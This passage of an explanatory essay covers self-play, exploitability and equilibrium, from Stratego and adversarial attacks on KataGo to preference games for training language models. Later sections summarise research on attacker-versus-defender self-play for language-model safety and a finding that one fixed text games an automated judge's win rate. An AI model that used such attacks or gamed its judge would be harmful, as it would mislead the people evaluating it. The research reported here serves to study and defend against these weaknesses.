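To test this, Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact best responses in five games, each with between 6 and 27 million information sets. One is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex on a 3 by 3 board in which the players don't see each other's moves. Previous research had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, or had compared programs only by playing them against each other.

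The study compared seven methods: neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, a regret-based method called ESCHER, DeepNash's method, magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a relative of PPO. For every game and method, it tested 50 combinations of settings three times each, for a total of 5,250 runs. It then repeated the best five combinations ten times each with new random seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

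PPO, magnetic mirror descent and an algorithm related to PPO had the lowest exploitability overall, with little difference between them. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's method matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. PSRO did well only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. Matches between the trained networks gave a similar ranking.

So in practice, the latest network from a simple method can be less exploitable than a network or population built to approximate the average. This is much stronger evidence than match results, because exploitability was measured with exact best responses. But it covers only the implementations and amount of training tested. Four of the five games are similar, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens exist. Ten million steps may also be too few for PSRO,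 which has to train a new response in every iteration. In preliminary experiments, all the methods were still improving at that point. The starting settings weren't quite equal either, because the generic methods began with a randomness bonus taken from earlier research on magnetic mirror descent, while the other methods mostly began with software defaults.

The experiment doesn't provide a regret bound or a convergence theorem for networks. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites proofs that policy gradients with a suitable penalty approach equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, but this gives no practical guarantee for a game with 10⁵³⁵ states.

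Fan and Farina also found a weakness in PPO that matters especially in games with mixed equilibria. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happened later in the same game. Suppose player 1 chooses heads in matching pennies, and player 2 tosses a fair coin. Heads is worth 0 on average, but PPO may record 1 or −1, depending on the coin. In chess this noise fades as the players settle on their best moves, but at a mixed equilibrium the players never stop randomising. Fan and Farina's version averages over the later actions the player could have taken, using a network that estimates the value of each. In medium-sized games, it reduced exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned alternatives.

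### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, an online games platform, and reached third place in its rankings.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained by self-play, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its self-play training took a week on 16 graphics processors, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. They estimate that this training used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's and 1/30 as many games.

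Ataraxos uses regularised policy gradients without averaging past strategies. The penalty and the updates start large and shrink together. The earlier formula for penalised multiplicative weights in matching pennies shows why they should shrink together. Near equilibrium, play spirals inwards only if the step size η is less than 2τ/(1 + τ²), where τ is the strength of the penalty. This limit is about 0.38 when τ = 0.2, but only 0.04 when τ = 0.02, so weakening the penalty without reducing the step size would make play spiral outwards again. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too quickly in Stratego brought fast early gains, but play then lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

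During a match, Ataraxos also searches before each move. A separate network generates many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move from them. It then treats the results as training data and applies one more regularised update to the current decision.

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players expand across a grid to capture each other's base, and each sees only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained by PPO for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self, without human games or a population of opponents, and was rewarded only for winning. Over two months on the public ladder, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It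 beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The network that Straka and colleagues deployed does use an average, but it is a moving average of parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. In three large training runs, the averaged network was stronger than the latest network at every test after the first few thousand updates. Its mean lead was 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games between the two. The tiny two-parameter network shows that the theorem doesn't explain this advantage. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. For Ataraxos, a similar average was at least as good as the latest network, and it varied less between training runs.

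### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but not to its parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

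The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, the adversary still won 97.3% of games. At ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, it won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

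Each such result puts a lower limit on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes black half of the time, the value of the game is 0. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo then means that its exploitability at that search level is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

Deploying an average of KataGo's past networks probably wouldn't have helped. In tests without search, an adversary trained against the final network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training. If it would also have beaten nearly all the networks in between, then one fixed strategy would have won almost every game against the last three quarters of the training history, while each side in self-play won only half. Even if that strategy had lost every game against the first quarter, each side's regret would be about 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 per game. By the identity, the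 duality gap of the average over all the networks would then be about 1, out of a maximum of 2. So low regret is the missing condition here. Self-play doesn't reveal this regret because it tests actions only in positions that arise when the network plays itself.

Match results don't measure exploitability either, because they show a program's average performance against the opponents it happens to meet, whereas exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against it. Go players had used KataGo for training and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, but 20 games are a far weaker test than training an adversary. A strong program's losses also don't show how exploitable it is, since even an equilibrium strategy loses many individual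 games when there is hidden information. The Generals.io program's 67 losses to one player therefore aren't evidence of a flaw.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a newer KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

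In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries to test each of three defences: KataGo's own, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network called a vision transformer.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions (December 2023) | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
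| Training from attack positions (December 2023) | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from attack positions (May 2024) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

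The gift attack exploits a new weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table use some form of the ring, and human players find these variations equally easy to defend against.

The defences made attacks require more computing, and more search usually helped the defender. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of this research, the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network falls to 27% when KataGo searches 65,536 positions per move. But attackers still needed much less computing than defenders. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% of the computing that went into the network it attacked.

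The nine alternating rounds resemble the double oracle algorithm, except that each new adversary trained against the latest defender instead of an equilibrium mixture of defenders. At moderate search levels, the final defender beat all the earlier adversaries but remained vulnerable to new ones, including the last in the series. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, so the defender saw few kinds of attack.

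The vision transformer's failure rules out the older network design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, because a program that plays only against an equal opponent has little incentive to explore unusual positions. But the transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from a general weakness of neural networks. They suggest PSRO and DeepNash's method as possible remedies but did not test either on Go.

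## What does the theorem say about training language models by self-play?

Unlike Go and Stratego, answering a question well has no rules that determine who wins. Researchers have turned it into a two-player zero-sum game by having a judge compare two answers. The theorem covers this game, but the methods that train large models on it meet only some of the theorem's conditions.

### The preference game

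Two players see the same prompt, and each writes an answer. A judge, usually a neural network that imitates human comparisons, picks the better one. Let P(y, y′) be the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′. The player who wrote y gets a payoff of P(y, y′) − 1/2, and the player who wrote y′ gets P(y′, y) − 1/2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the payoffs add up to zero. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, so it is a mixed strategy in this game, which the field calls a "policy".

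Swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the payoff, so the game is symmetric and its value is 0. At equilibrium, the judge prefers no rival policy more than half of the time. A policy's exploitability is how far above one half the best rival gets. (A judge who favours whichever answer comes first breaks the symmetry. Asking twice, with the order reversed, and averaging the results restores it.)

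The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead gives each answer a single score r and assumes that P(y, y′) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), which is the Bradley–Terry model. It then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. No set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three answers and three groups of people. Suppose 30% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and 35% prefer answer 3 to answer 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and tosses a coin. A judge who predicts the choice of a random person then has these preferences:

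| Probability of preferring | to answer 1 | to answer 2 | to answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | 50% | 35% | 67.5% |
| **Answer 2** | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| **Answer 3** | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% |

Answer 2 beats answer 1, answer 1 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 2. No score can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(2) > r(1) > r(3) > r(2). If one fits scores using equally many comparisons of each pair, answer 1 gets the highest score because it wins 51.25% of its comparisons with the other two. A policy that maximises the score always gives answer 1, and a rival that always gives answer 2 beats it 65% of the time.

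The equilibrium policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Against it, answer 1 loses 0.15 × 0.35 on average to answer 2 and gains 0.175 × 0.30 from answer 3. Both amounts are 0.0525, so answer 1 breaks even, as do the other two answers.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium policy reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a policy that maximises a score. This is true when the preferences form a cycle. But if there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer the first, both policies always give the first.

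### One learner for both sides

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single learner can play both sides of this game. If the players start with the same policy x and use the same update rule, each answer i would earn (Ax)ᵢ for either of them, where A is the payoff matrix. They therefore make the same update and have the same policy in the next round, so only one model needs to be stored.

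The theorem also becomes simpler. A policy earns exactly 0 against itself, so its regret R after T rounds is what the best fixed answer would have earned against all its past versions. That is T times what the same answer earns against the average policy. Hence

exploitability of the average policy = R/T.

Swamy and colleagues call their method self-play preference optimisation. Its theoretical version is multiplicative weights, which here scores each answer by how likely the judge is to prefer it to an answer from the current policy.

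They tested a practical version on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. With three options and cyclic preferences, it found the equilibrium almost exactly, while learning from scores usually ended up choosing a single option. In another test, a four-legged robot walked on a plane, and the judge always preferred the 45-degree sector just ahead of the one where the robot had stopped. During training, the robot's stopping point kept moving in full circles. Its average behaviour matched the equilibrium, but at any moment a rival that stopped one sector further round could beat it. The practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data, so in a game like this the returned policy lacks the property that the theorem guarantees.

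### How many rounds the guarantee needs

The regret bound for multiplicative weights is √(T ln n / 2), where n is now the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and answers of 500 pieces, ln n is about 5,760. To guarantee that no rival wins more than 55% of the time, training would need about 1.2 million rounds, each updating every answer's probability exactly.

Starting from a trained model helps, because the bound against a particular rival then depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that rival from the starting policy instead of ln n. For rivals with a divergence of up to 20, about 4,000 rounds are enough. But experiments with language models often run for only three rounds, which gives a bound of 1.8 on exploitability against the same rivals. That bound is uninformative because exploitability can't exceed 0.5.

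### Why researchers avoid the average

To use the average policy, one would store every past model and pick one at random for each prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a thousand versions would need 16 terabytes. Computing the average policy's next word directly is no easier, because it requires running every past model and weighting each one's prediction by the probability that model gave to the answer so far. The weighting is needed for the same reason as in Kuhn poker.

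Munos and colleagues avoid this with the regularised game described earlier, which has a penalty of strength τ. The reference policy is usually the model before this stage of training. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Form a mixture in which each answer's probability is proportional to (current probability)^(1 − ητ) × (reference probability)^(ητ).
2. Multiply each answer's probability in the mixture by exp(η × the probability that the judge prefers it to an answer from the mixture), and rescale.

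The penalised version of multiplicative weights described earlier is almost the same, but it plays against the current policy instead of the mixture. If the three groups in the example are equally large, plain multiplicative weights with η = 1 circles the equilibrium about once every 65 rounds and ends each circle about 35% further away. Nash-MD with τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference halves its distance to the equilibrium about every 127 rounds.

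Munos and colleagues prove that, with a shrinking step size, the divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. A rival playing against that equilibrium wins with probability at most 1/2 + τ × the rival's divergence from the reference. With τ = 0.01, a rival at a divergence of 10 wins at most 60% of the time, but the bound takes about 8 million rounds to guarantee that the policy is within 0.01 of the equilibrium. Raising τ to 0.1 cuts this to about 80,000 rounds, but the formula then gives a value above 1 for the same rival and so no longer limits how often it wins. The proof also assumes that the policy has a separate probability for every answer and that each is updated exactly, which is not true of any large model.

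*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) equates the regularised equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from economics in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

Other recent research tries to avoid the penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that the current policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges geometrically, even if the game has several equilibria, as long as one of them gives every answer a positive probability. The three-answer example meets this condition. A real language model can hardly meet it, because every answer, including gibberish, would then have to win exactly half of the time against the equilibrium policy.

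*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most of these analyses also treat the judge's preferences as fixed and known. It argues that a learner that has to discover them from comparisons needs to explore answers deliberately. Learners do at least see both answers in each comparison, and this kind of feedback allows the faster rates proved by Hait and colleagues.

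### What the experiments measured

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare 14 policies in pairs. PaLM 2 Large chose every trained policy's summaries over the starting model's at least 94% of the time. A version of Nash-MD whose opponent stayed close to the current policy beat all 13 others, including plain self-play (59% of the time) and the standard method with scores (60%). Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with the standard method isn't fair, since the two methods learned from different judges.

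Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fitted the multiplicative-weights update directly. In each round, their method (SPPO) samples several answers per prompt, has a small judge compare them, and trains the model so that

log(new probability / old probability) ≈ η × (win rate − 1/2).

The exact update subtracts the logarithm of a rescaling factor instead of η/2. These terms are nearly equal for small η because a policy wins half the time against itself. Wu and colleagues prove that the gap of the average policy shrinks as 1/√T if the network can fit each exact update perfectly.

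The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark uses a judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. A model based on Llama 3 8B and trained with SPPO won 38.8% of comparisons, after adjustment for the judge's bias toward long answers. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports 47.5% for a modified version and describes the original kind of self-play as prone to rapid collapse.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt a related method, Direct Nash Optimization. Its theoretical version returns the average policy. Its practical version samples answers, has a stronger model rate them, and trains on pairs with clearly different ratings. Three rounds of training raised the adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

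Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to the practical method. They never evaluated the average policy, which would have been easy with only three versions to store, although the regret bound is uninformative after three rounds. They also didn't test cyclic preferences, the main reason to use a game instead of scores. Each result comes from a single training run.

The higher win rates are still evidence that these methods produce more responses that the judge prefers. But a win rate against GPT-4o measures the payoff against only one fixed opponent. Estimating exploitability would require training a rival against the finished model, as researchers did with KataGo.

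### An equilibrium depends on its judge

An equilibrium policy does well according to the game's judge, whether or not that judge is right. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the equilibrium policy writes maximum-length answers.

In Tsai and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4o wrote example answers, rated the candidates during training and judged the final test. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from imitating GPT-4o's style. When another model from the Llama family rated the candidates, the Llama model kept 62% of its gain against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o still judged the final test. Mistral's answers grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters on average, possibly because they became more informative or because longer answers received better ratings.

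Tsai and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from Zheng and colleagues (2025), who found that giving the same text as the answer to every question achieves an adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. In a preference game with such a judge, an equilibrium policy would have to win at least half the time against that text. Ordinary good answers would not be enough, so better convergence could make the policy worse for its users.

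### Training on language games

Some developers use games with their own rules. In the game used in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), an attacker tries to get a defender to unknowingly say a secret word. One model plays both roles, and in each stage it learns from games between frozen copies of itself.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and a policy gradient method made the winning side's moves more likely. The players' rewards always summed to zero, so the games met the theorem's zero-sum condition.

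One model can play both roles, even though they differ. If a coin toss decides who plays which role, any two-player zero-sum game becomes symmetric, and a complete strategy covers both roles. As with other neural networks, the theorem's conditions are not met, because the update has no regret bound and developers use the latest model instead of the average.

Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly studied whether practice at games improves reasoning elsewhere. On eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after training on all three games, and to 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had further training, gained 2 points. These results measure transfer to other tasks, and a model could improve at mathematics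 without getting closer to equilibrium in poker.

The method also needed to keep a separate running average of past results for each role and subtract it from the reward. Without this, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

### Attackers and defenders

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to safety. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender responds, and a reward model scores the response between −1 and 1. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it.

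The paper proves that if a plain refusal always scores 0, then at equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, which is impossible at equilibrium.

If the defender randomises, this argument limits only its average score. On a prompt that the attacker never uses at equilibrium, the defender could give a harmful response one time in ten and make up the lost score with helpful ones. "Safe" also means safe as judged by the reward model.

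The game that Liu, Jiang and colleagues used for training isn't quite zero-sum. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and earns extra rewards for keeping the original intent and for using the right format. These extra rewards depend only on the attacker's output, so subtracting them from the defender's reward would make that part of the game zero-sum again without changing either player's incentives. But they weaken the safety guarantee, because if a prompt reduces the attacker's extra rewards by c, the attacker has no reason to use it unless it lowers the defender's score by more than c. The defender also gets a format reward, but this can depend on the attacker's prompt, so the same subtraction doesn't work there.

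In experiments on five models, the method reduced the success rate of attacks on safety-trained models by up to 95%. Attackers trained against a changing defender scored 17.8% higher on a measure of how much their attacks varied in meaning than attackers trained against a fixed one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

### Do language models themselves have low regret?

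In all these methods, the learner is the training algorithm. A language model can also play a repeated game with its parameters fixed, choosing each move based on a description of past rounds in its prompt. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*. Models such as GPT-4 were given the past losses of every action and chose how to play next. In many of the tests, including repeated games between models, their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

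GPT-4 even did well on an alternating sequence like the one that defeats follow the leader, because the pattern is easy to continue. But its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the alternation was noisy, or when the loss always fell on the action it favoured. A no-regret algorithm must keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds in both cases. Park and colleagues then trained small networks directly to minimise regret, which helped in these cases. They proved that, for a simple one-layer network, this training can produce a known no-regret algorithm.

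Language models had more trouble with bandit feedback. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly between options with fixed but unknown chances of a reward. The only setup that explored reliably was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a supplied summary of each option's results. In most other setups, the model often stopped trying the best option after a few early rounds and never returned to it.

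These models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Good results in such tests still wouldn't show that a model is a no-regret player, because the definition covers every possible opponent, not just the few in a test.
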